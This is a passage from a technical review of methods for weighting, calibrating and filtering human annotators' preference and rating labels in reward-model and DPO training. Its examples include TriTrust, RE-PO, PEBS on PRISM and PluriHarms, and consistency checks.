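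To test the reliability estimates, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels on UltraFeedback pairs as the truth and reversed a controlled share of them. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first with one simulated annotator and then with two. In the second test, they kept one annotator's labels fixed and made the other's steadily noisier. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely in both tests. These conditions were easy because each simulated annotator labelled the whole dataset and the reversals were random. The two annotators also judged the same pairs, so the second test didn't cover the case where every pair has a single label.

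The only test with real people used MultiPref and estimated a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. With DPO, the AlpacaEval score rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. With a different AI judge, the gains were similar, at 4.1 and 2.7 points. RGPO, which unlike this method uses the overlap in MultiPref, gained 2.7 points with the same Llama model and DPO loss, but the two papers' training set-ups differ.

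The MultiPref result doesn't show that knowing who gave each label helped. RE-PO gained 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral on UltraFeedback with one reliability shared by all annotators, and 4.4 and 3.0 on MultiPref with a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. Rerunning MultiPref with one shared reliability would separate the effect of annotator identity from the effect of giving less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability.

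### TriTrust and reversed raters

Someone who reads a rating scale backwards gives labels that are wrong but informative. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed TriTrust for such cases in robot control, where raters compare recordings of a robot's behaviour. It uses the steepness formula but lets the multiplier, which they call trust, become negative:

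P(rater prefers A) = σ(trust × (reward of A − reward of B)).

Positive trust means that the rater's labels follow the reward model, and zero means that they are unrelated to it. At a trust of −1, a rater's vote for A has the same effect as a reliable rater's vote for B. Each label changes the rater's trust in proportion to

(1 if the rater chose A, otherwise 0, minus the predicted probability of A) × (reward of A − reward of B).

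A rater's trust rises if they keep choosing the response with the higher reward and falls if they keep choosing the other. A label has no effect on trust when the two rewards are equal. Hosseini and colleagues divide all trust values by the largest absolute value, which keeps them between −1 and 1. They also multiply each label's loss by the relative size of the rater's trust, which reduces the influence of random raters more quickly.

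The main experiment used four simulated experts who labelled separate sets of pairs. Three usually chose the better behaviour, and the fourth usually chose the worse one. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, TriTrust succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which gives all experts equal weight, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust's success rate. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 points, and none of the other preference-based methods scored above 570. When the fourth expert answered at random instead, all the methods learned the tasks and the differences were smaller.

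Reversed experts can be more useful than random ones. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random experts led to a score of 263. Replacing one random expert with a reversed one raised the score to 533. In another test on the same task, the same reward model learned more slowly with Crowd-BT's formula than with signed trust and finished with a lower score.

All of these experts were simulated, and consistently reversed annotators are probably rare among people who have passed a screening test. They would be easy to identify with a few gold items. Partial disagreement is more likely. For example, an annotator might prefer short answers in a group that prefers long ones but agree with the group about accuracy. A single trust value cannot represent both. In simulations, a rater who reversed their answers a quarter or half of the time ended up with trust near zero or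 slightly above it, so the model lost most of that rater's good labels along with the bad ones.

### A weight for each comparison

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each comparison its own weight w instead of estimating each rater's reliability. This weight enters the likelihood in the same place as Crowd-BT's η. The method therefore works on datasets without annotator names, and it can give one careless label a low weight without lowering the weights of the rater's other labels.

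If each label's weight could vary freely, training could discount any label that contradicted the model's predictions, so the method penalizes every weight below 1. The first 7% of updates use plain DPO to give the model some basis for its predictions. After that, each label keeps its full weight unless the model's prediction contradicts it by more than a cutoff. In the language-model test, the cutoff was 0.85 standard deviations of recent reward gaps, and a label contradicted by two standard deviations settled at a weight of about 0.64. Other settings can reduce a weight to 0, which reverses the label, but in this test no weight could fall below 0.54.

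In the test, the researchers randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of a DPO model trained on the unaltered labels, averaged over three runs.

| Method | No reversals | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
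| rDPO, given the true error rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO became much worse as more labels were reversed, while Reliability-Weighted DPO did not. But the win rates don't show that Reliability-Weighted DPO did better because it found the reversed labels. PLC-DPO, which partly treats each label as reversed, did equally well even though its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed, so they may have helped for another reason, such as keeping the model from fitting any label too closely.

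The weights detected errors only moderately well, flagging 30% to 31% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. In simulations where every reversal was on an easy pair and the model had the right form, the method flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the others.

Part of the difficulty is that one label carries little information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a limit for the case where someone knows the true scores and has to decide whether a label was reversed, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

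1 / (1 + e^d),

where d is the size of the gap between the true scores. With a gap of 1 the decision is wrong 27% of the time, and with a gap of 2 it is wrong 12% of the time. More data about other pairs cannot reduce these figures. To find every reversed label in a dataset of n comparisons, the gaps have to be around log n, which is about 10 for 20,000 comparisons.

A rater's reliability can be estimated from many labels together. Suppose an annotator with η = 0.8 judges 184 pairs, the average in MultiPref, and each pair has a known gap of 2. The standard error of the estimated η is then 0.04. If every gap is 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.15, because even a perfect annotator would often choose the worse response. The model's uncertainty about the gaps adds error, so an annotator with only a few dozen labels on close pairs is hard to rate this way.

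### Reversing everything fits equally well

If trust values can be negative, changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the model's prediction for every label unchanged. Suppose response A has a reward of 2, response B has a reward of 0, and a rater has a trust of 1. The model predicts that the rater chooses A 88% of the time. After the sign change, the prediction is σ(−1 × (−2 − 0)), which is also 88%. The labels therefore fit two solutions equally well. One trusts the reliable raters, and the other treats them all as reversed and gives bad responses high rewards. Crowd-BT has the same problem, because its predictions stay the same when every reward changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η.

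The labels do not determine which solution is right, so each method relies on an assumption. TriTrust starts with equal trust for all raters and a reward of exactly zero for everything. Its first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry step that weights all raters equally, so the larger group determines the direction. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with starting from large random rewards, using 200 simulated runs for each group of raters. The table shows how often the reward model ended up pointing in the right direction.

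| Raters | Random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With ten raters, the zero start was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but it failed when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones.

Crowd-BT makes a similar assumption by starting every η at 1. In a simulation where η averaged 0.33, this produced a nearly reversed ranking, with only 10.9% of item pairs in the correct order. Gold items can replace the assumption. Starting each rater's η at their accuracy on five gold pairs raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 89.7%. Reliability-Weighted DPO starts from a DPO model trained as if the labels were correct, and its penalty is smaller when a few labels get low reliability than when most do. RE-PO starts from a reliability of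 0.9.

Hired annotators who have passed a screening test will almost always satisfy the assumption of a reliable majority, so a complete reversal is unlikely. A reversal limited to one part of the data is harder to rule out. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the rewards and trust values have only one solution, apart from the mirror image and differences in scale, when raters share some comparisons. They say that the proof doesn't cover raters who share none, who are connected only by the common reward model. If only one annotator labels legal questions, a flexible model could learn that person's mistakes as the correct standard for legal answers. Spreading each subject across several annotators reduces this risk even if every pair still gets one label.

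### When the model is wrong and the rater is right

The model used to check the labels was trained on labels from the same annotators, so this method has the same weakness as weighting peer graders by agreement. A rater who notices a flaw that most others miss loses influence.

Suppose an expert judges 100 pairs and is always right. In 60 ordinary pairs, the model gives the expert's label a probability of 0.9. In the other 40, one response contains a subtle error that the model has learned to ignore, so it gives the expert's label a probability of only 0.1. A second annotator misses all of these errors and always chooses the label that the model rates as more probable. Both annotators start with an estimated reliability of 0.9. The table shows the results of RE-PO's formulas when the model is held fixed.

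| | Confidence on ordinary pairs | Confidence on pairs with an error | New reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, round 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Expert, round 2 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Expert, final | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.625 |
| Second annotator, round 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Second annotator, final | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first round, the confidence in one of the expert's disputed labels is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5. The final estimated reliability is 0.625 for the expert, who is right every time, and a perfect score for the other annotator, who is right on only 60 pairs.

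This also prevents training from correcting the model's errors. In plain DPO, the expert's label on a disputed pair pushes the model with force 0.9 and the other annotator's label pushes back with 0.1, so the model moves quickly towards the right answer. With the final reliabilities, the expert's push is only 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06 while the other annotator's is still 0.1, so the model moves slightly further in the wrong direction.

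*RE-PO* acknowledges that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to incorrect labels, but says that its experiments started from instruction-tuned models with good preferences, that the estimates stayed stable across many settings, and that they remained accurate when the researchers injected noise. This is a good answer for random errors, which a model is unlikely to share, but it doesn't address a mistake that most annotators make. A good starting model also offers less protection than it seems to, because DPO normally measures implicit reward as a change from that model. Every response therefore begins with a reward of zero and every p begins at 0.5, and the model's later estimate for a pair depends heavily on the labels.

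*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* states this limit more explicitly. Its theory requires the first DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. The paper notes that even a minority of wrong labels can prevent this if the errors follow a pattern, and the method then stays near the wrong answer. In simulations where the errors depended on an irrelevant feature and biased the DPO fit, the weights reduced the error in the estimated direction only from 0.59 to 0.57 radians. When 40% of the labels were wrong in this way, no method recovered the direction.

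If training passes over the data more than once, the model also scores labels it was already trained on, which makes an annotator's mistakes look more plausible. CrowdGrader avoids the equivalent problem by leaving out a student's own grade when it calculates the consensus. A company could do the same by scoring each annotator with a model trained only on other people's labels. That would remove an annotator's influence on their own score, but it wouldn't correct for mistakes that the others share.

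The confidence scores can at least show where to look for such mistakes. In the example, the expert's 40 disputed labels have a confidence of 0.16, and an accidental click on an obvious pair would also score low. The formula cannot tell these cases apart, but another expert often could by reading the two responses.

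## Correcting each rater's use of the scale

Bias correction accounted for up to 95% of the reported gain in the Coursera courses, but preference labels don't need it, because an annotator's constant bias cancels when they compare two responses. Some projects instead ask annotators to score each response separately, and then it matters again how generous each annotator is. Annotators also differ in how much of the scale they use. If one spreads scores from 5 to 95 and another stays between 60 and 80, the same difference in quality produces a much larger gap in the first annotator's scores.

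### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects both habits after a reward model has been trained, without changing the model. The name stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage". For each rater, the method fits a straight line:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise.

The offset corresponds to bias in the classroom models. The slope is how many points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward.

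A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the population average:

- shrunk estimate = w × rater's own estimate + (1 − w) × population average
- w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate, which falls as the rater gives more scores. The priors in PG1 work similarly, but Piech and colleagues set them in advance, while PEBS estimates τ² and the average from the data.

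In Raj's main dataset, which uses a 100-point scale, the offsets have a variance of 115.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. The sampling variance of an offset is therefore about 23.5² divided by the number of ratings. The table compares two raters whose offsets, each estimated from the rater's own ratings, are both 20 points above average.

| | 6 ratings | 60 ratings |
|---|---|---|
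| Sampling variance V | 92 | 9.2 |
| Weight w on the rater's own estimate | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Offset after shrinkage | 11.1 points above average | 18.5 points above average |

Slopes can be harder to estimate. For the rater with the least certain slope, V is about four times τ², so the rater's own estimate gets a weight of only 0.2.

### Results on PRISM

The main dataset is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, and the instructions steered many conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants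 the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at each turn. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good.

Raj trained a reward model on preference pairs from PRISM and fitted a line for each of the 1,394 participants with at least six usable scores. To test this, Raj repeatedly hid a fifth of each person's scores and predicted them from a line fitted to the rest.

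| Correction | Root-mean-square error | Change from one common line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Fitting a separate line for each rater accounts for 1.79 points of the improvement over the common line, and shrinkage adds another 0.40. Shrinkage matters more for raters with few scores. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the common line without shrinkage, but only five to beat it with shrinkage. At around three ratings, even the shrunk lines did worse, so Raj recommends the common line until a rater has given five.

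The correction made predictions worse for 28% of participants. It pulls people with unusual standards and few ratings towards an average that doesn't fit them, and Raj warns that such people may come disproportionately from under-represented groups. The gain fell to 5.9% when the test hid whole conversations instead of random scores. In that test, P-GenRM, a competing method that sorts users into learned types, gained 8.1% but needed extra computation for each prediction.

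An error of 23 points on a 100-point scale is still large, and imprecise use of the slider explains little of it. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which two or more models gave a participant the same answer, and the participant's scores for those answers differed by only 5.8 points on average. Most of the remaining error probably comes from preferences that the reward model fails to predict.

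It is also unclear what the offsets measure. A participant who gives low scores throughout may be harsh, or the models may serve that person badly, in which case subtracting the offset erases a real complaint. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data, because people wrote their own prompts and rarely saw the same response. Only 40 prompt-response pairs have scores from at least two people, and the highest and lowest scores for each pair were 35.4 points apart on average. Many of these exchanges were greetings, and eight people's scores for one standard offer of help ranged from 21 to 100. Such wide disagreement about a greeting looks more like different uses of the slider than different values, but it is weak evidence about why scores differ for answers on abortion or religion.

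### Harm ratings and the models that failed

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests a user might send to an AI system, so the dataset tests PEBS on another kind of judgment. PEBS reduced the error by 9.7% compared with using one common line for all raters.

Because everyone scored the same prompts, differences between people's average scores cannot come from the material, but they can reflect real disagreement about harm. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. PEBS treats these differences the same way it treats a habit of using the upper end of the slider.

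The method failed on two of four base models in a test that had no individual raters. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rating categories (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as if they were raters. The table shows how the correction changed the error on coherence scores after each model was trained to predict either coherence or verbosity.

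| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% lower | 43% lower |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% lower (not significant) | 42% lower |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 110% higher | 43% lower |
| Llama-3-8B | 171% higher | 43% lower |

The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence score to every response. This makes a slope hard to estimate, because lines with very different slopes fit tightly bunched points about equally well. Raj reports the pattern but doesn't claim it caused the failures. Training on verbosity fixed the coherence scores but made the correction harmful for verbosity itself on all four models. This may be because shrinkage pulls the category a model has learned to predict towards the average of four categories it hasn't.

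We can learn little about human raters from these failures. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried, including a smaller Llama model. But the failures do suggest checking that a reward model's scores vary enough before fitting lines to them.

### Why pairwise accuracy stays the same

PEBS cannot change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer if the rater's slope is positive. Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.5 and 0.5. For a rater with a slope of 12 and an offset of 50, the predicted ratings are 68 and 56. For a rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 80, they are 87.5 and 82.5. The first response has the higher predicted rating in both cases, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves the order.

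Raj states this as a proposition, and the PRISM results are consistent with it. The predictions ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly with both the common line and the shrunk individual lines. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, which would reverse that person's order, but this did not affect the measured accuracy. The same property makes accuracy useful for comparing reward models with different scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses measures that depend only on the sign of the score difference, because its size depends on each model's arbitrary units.

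The correction can change the size of a gap. In the example, the two raters' gaps are 12 and 5 points, and only the slopes cause this difference because the offsets cancel. But slopes contributed little to the improvement on PRISM. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%, and correcting both reduced it by 8.58%. The offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, since it mostly comes from learning each person's average rating. On PluriHarms, either correction alone increased the error. PEBS fits each rater's slope and offset together, so replacing only one with the population average may leave a line that misses the rater's usual scores.

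The standard reward-model loss and the DPO loss both depend on gap sizes. On held-out PRISM pairs, the correction lowered the Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But an offset cannot affect this loss when the same person rated both responses, so the improvement must have come from the slopes.

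Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new models on those pairs with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. The proposition doesn't cover this procedure, because the training labels change. But if one rater scored both responses in a pair, the uncorrected reward would choose the same winner as the corrected one. The gain may therefore come from replacing human labels with a reward model's predictions. Relabelling the pairs with uncorrected rewards and comparing the results would test this.

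A project that trains on the strength of preferences has more use for the slopes. Lambert describes a loss from Meta's Llama 2 that subtracts a margin m, such as the difference between two ratings:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

If one annotator rates two responses 5 and 2 and another rates them 4 and 3, the reward model must score the preferred response higher by a margin three times as large for the first annotator. This is a mistake if both annotators see the same difference in quality but use the scale differently. The Llama 3 team later dropped the margin because its improvements were diminishing.

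*ResponseRank* learns preference strength without estimating slopes. It ranks comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered. It can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, so that a slow annotator's fastest answers count as strong preferences even if a quick annotator would have taken half the time. In simulations with different response speeds, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance.

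### Assessors linked by shared items

PEBS uses a reward model to put raters on a common scale. Panels that judge grant proposals or research papers usually have no such model, and their members, like hired annotators, haven't submitted any of the work. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Parker and colleagues, 2015) shows how such a panel can correct for bias by using the items that more than one member has scored.

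Each assessor gives a score and an uncertainty, such as 70 plus or minus 5. The method then finds the values and biases that minimise

sum of [confidence × (score − value of item − bias of assessor)²], where confidence = 1 / uncertainty².

These are inverse-variance weights again, but the assessor declares the reliability of each score instead of having the method estimate it from agreement.

Suppose assessor A gives proposals 1 and 2 scores of 70 and 60, and assessor B gives proposals 2 and 3 scores of 50 and 65, all with equal confidence. On proposal 2, A's score is 10 points higher than B's. Biases of +5 for A and −5 for B explain this difference and average zero. Subtracting them gives the three proposals values of 65, 55 and 70. Plain averages would be 70, 55 and 65, which would wrongly rank proposal 1 above proposal 3.

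If B had scored a fourth proposal instead of proposal 2, it would be impossible to tell from the scores whether A was generous or had received better proposals. Putting assessors on a common scale requires every two of them to be linked by shared items, either directly or through other assessors. For example, A and C can be compared if both share items with B. If the panel splits into groups with no shared items, adding 10 points to every item's value in one group and subtracting 10 from its assessors' biases fits the scores equally well.

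Estimates of assessors' relative bias are unreliable when few shared proposals link them. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference in bias between two assessors, estimated from one shared proposal, has a standard error of 14 points. MacKay and colleagues therefore recommend planning in advance who scores what, so that every item gets enough attention and the links between assessors are strong.

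In their simulation, 15 assessors scored 3,000 items, and the biases varied as much as the true values did. With two assessors per item, plain averages were off by about 10 points. Averaging needed more than six assessors per item to reduce the error to 6 points, while bias correction needed only two or three. Weighting scores by the assessors' declared confidence reduced the error by about one more point. The simulated assessors knew exactly how uncertain they were, but real people may not. The method gives an overconfident assessor too much weight and has no check against this.

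The evidence from a real panel is less clear. In the journal version, MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017) analysed adapted data from a university competition in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals. Only five of the top ten proposals by plain average stayed in the top ten after correction for bias and confidence. A statistical comparison that penalised the correction's extra parameters slightly favoured plain averaging, but gave no strong reason to prefer either method. Each proposal had only two scores, too few to show whether the assessors differed in standards or had received proposals of different quality.

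Researchers can also add links between sets of scores after collecting them. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-quality dataset from seven sessions, each with a different kind of distortion. Participants used the scale differently in each session, so the researchers had people re-rate some images from all seven sessions and used the new scores to align the rest.

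PRISM has too few shared responses for this approach, so PEBS depends on the reward model to link its raters. If the models answer one group's questions badly and the reward model doesn't score those answers lower, that group's low ratings will look like harshness. Having every participant rate the same few dozen responses would have provided a direct check.

### Scores from different raters

The correction is most useful when different people score the responses being compared. Offsets in PRISM have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If two randomly chosen participants each scored one of two responses whose true scores were 10 points apart, their offsets alone would put the responses in the wrong order 26% of the time. Correcting the offsets with PEBS would reduce this to about 16% if each person had given six ratings, and to less than 1% with 60. These figures assume that the offsets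 reflect how people use the scale rather than real differences in what they think of the responses.

Having the same person score both responses removes the offsets without requiring more ratings. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with professional translators who judged machine translations one at a time. They simulated repeated studies by drawing from nearly 140,000 ratings and checked how often a second study confirmed the first one's ranking of the translation systems. They strongly recommend giving one rater all the systems' translations of the same text. Their recommendation to rescale each rater's scores is weaker, because rescaling helped most in studies that didn't follow their other advice.

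Offsets also matter less when many raters score a random mix of systems, because the offsets tend to average out. Kirk and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of the 21 models from raw scores as from scores adjusted for each participant's average and spread. Offsets may not average out when the goal is a reliable score for each individual response.

Another option is to keep only the order of each rater's scores, which removes the offset and any positive slope but also discards some useful information. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that a method using the scores can beat every method using only the rankings, even if each reviewer distorts the scale arbitrarily. When the distortion is just a slope and an offset, estimating it can also help. In simulations of conference reviewing, *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) found that correcting scores reduced errors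 considerably even when the reviewers' slopes and offsets were unknown beforehand.

When one annotator chooses between two responses, little is left to correct. On MultiPref, where annotators compare responses on a five-point scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.5%, although a formula based on a pilot sample had predicted 18%. Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that ratings are normally distributed, which a five-point scale violates. A model for ordered categories could avoid that problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses one to estimate each rater's severity in judging hate speech. But severity is also a constant bias, so it cancels when one annotator compares two responses.

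## Weighting raters by their consistency with themselves

Weighting raters by their agreement with others makes a careful rater with a minority view look unreliable. Weighting them by self-consistency avoids this because it depends only on how well each rater's judgments agree with one another.

### A careful minority under an agreement weight

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. In half of the pairs, the two responses differ only in length, and everyone always follows their own group's taste. In the other half, one response is clearly better and everyone chooses it. Five random annotators judge each pair, and each annotator judges many pairs. EM starts from the majority vote and estimates a single accuracy for each annotator, which gives these log-odds weights:

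| | Accuracy, short-answer group | Weight | Accuracy, long-answer group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95.8% | 3.13 | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Round 2 | 99.8% | 5.99 | 52.3% | 0.09 |

An annotator who prefers long answers wins the first vote on a length pair only if at least two of the other four also prefer them, which happens 35% of the time. After round 1, one annotator from the short-answer group outweighs four from the long-answer group (3.13 to a combined 2.91). The plain majority vote picks the long answer in 16% of the length pairs, but the weighted vote picks it in only 0.2%. By round 2, the long-answer group has also lost nearly all its influence on the clear pairs, even though its members are always right on those.

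A consistency weight would treat the two groups equally, because everyone in the example would repeat their answers.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) reports the same problem in simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority. Each item had five labels, and some annotators answered at random part of the time. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three later models recovered fewer of the minority's true labels but remained accurate for the majority.

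### Why annotators disagree

Differences in taste explain much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows how often Zhang and colleagues found each cause in their samples of contested pairs. Disagreement over a single pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
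| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6). Length was the most common cause in both datasets. If some annotators generally prefer short answers and others long ones, their disagreements will follow a pattern and won't average out the way random mistakes do. But disagreement about length could also come from annotators whose own preferences change from one judgment to the next. Comparing single judgments from different annotators can't distinguish these cases.

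### Four kinds of answer and four checks

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. They distinguish four kinds of response:

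- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. It carries no information about values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording or the occasion.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task or its execution, such as a misread scale or an unread response.
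- A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, although these may not be fully formed.

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of an annotator's consistency:

- over time, by repeating an item in a later session
- across wordings, by asking about the same content in different words
- across orders, by showing the same two responses in reverse order
- across related items, by comparing judgments that concern the same value.

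For time, wording and order, the score is the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same answer. On a 100-point scale, answers within about 15 points of each other can count as the same. For related items, the score is a correlation. A developer combines the four scores into one reliability, for instance as a weighted average or by taking the lowest, and then trains the reward model with

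loss = sum over annotators of (reliability × loss on that annotator's labels).

An annotator with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 has a reliability of 0.75 under an equal average and 0.4 under the minimum.

Under this formula, the labels of someone who chooses between two responses at random still keep half their weight, because that person repeats their answer half the time and so scores about 0.5 on repeated pairs. Replacing each score with 2 × (score − 0.5) would reduce this weight to about zero.

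Annotators can also be inconsistent because two responses are close in quality. Suppose half the annotators always prefer A and the other half choose at random. With equal weights, A gets 75% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of 1.10 in reward. Halving the second group's weight raises A's share to 83% and its lead to 1.61. This is an improvement if the second group didn't read the responses. If they read both and found them equally good, the weights exaggerate A's advantage. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from.

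The researchers recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But for an annotator with 184 labels, the MultiPref average, 5% to 8% is only 9 to 15 repeats. Even with 20 repeats, the consistency score of an annotator who gives the same answer 80% of the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

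### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets don't deliberately repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar items that the same person had rated. They used the response ratings in PRISM and the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to contain many borderline cases. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 of the results. The participants lived in the United States and took about 65 minutes each. Eight of the 108 failed an attention check. The remaining 100 gave average ratings of 92 to three extra prompts that were clearly harmful and 7 to three that were clearly benign, so they seem to have paid attention.

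Ghafouri and colleagues measured the similarity of prompts with a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They compared a person's ratings of two prompts if the prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

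Some of the inconsistencies counted in PRISM may be justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses, and a person can reasonably score different responses differently. The researchers also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, but this figure appears to come from a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs. Many of those pairs probably contain different answers, because participants rated several models' answers to the same message.

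In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

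All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, largely because the coding rules were based on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Raters in PRISM also saw several answers to an opening message together, so a greeting may have scored higher next to poor answers than next to good ones. Since the researchers classified only inconsistent cases, the results don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

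In PluriHarms, the similar items came from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between these two versions, so participants may have seen a real difference. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, but participants rated it as less harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were more harmful.

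### Leaving out the less consistent half

To study how inconsistency affects combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each participant with at least five ratings in a theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random.

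They then split the participants at the median inconsistency, so "filtering" here means leaving out about half of them. The more consistent half rated harm 13.19 points higher on average. Inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65.

The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shift that filtering causes. Leaving out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

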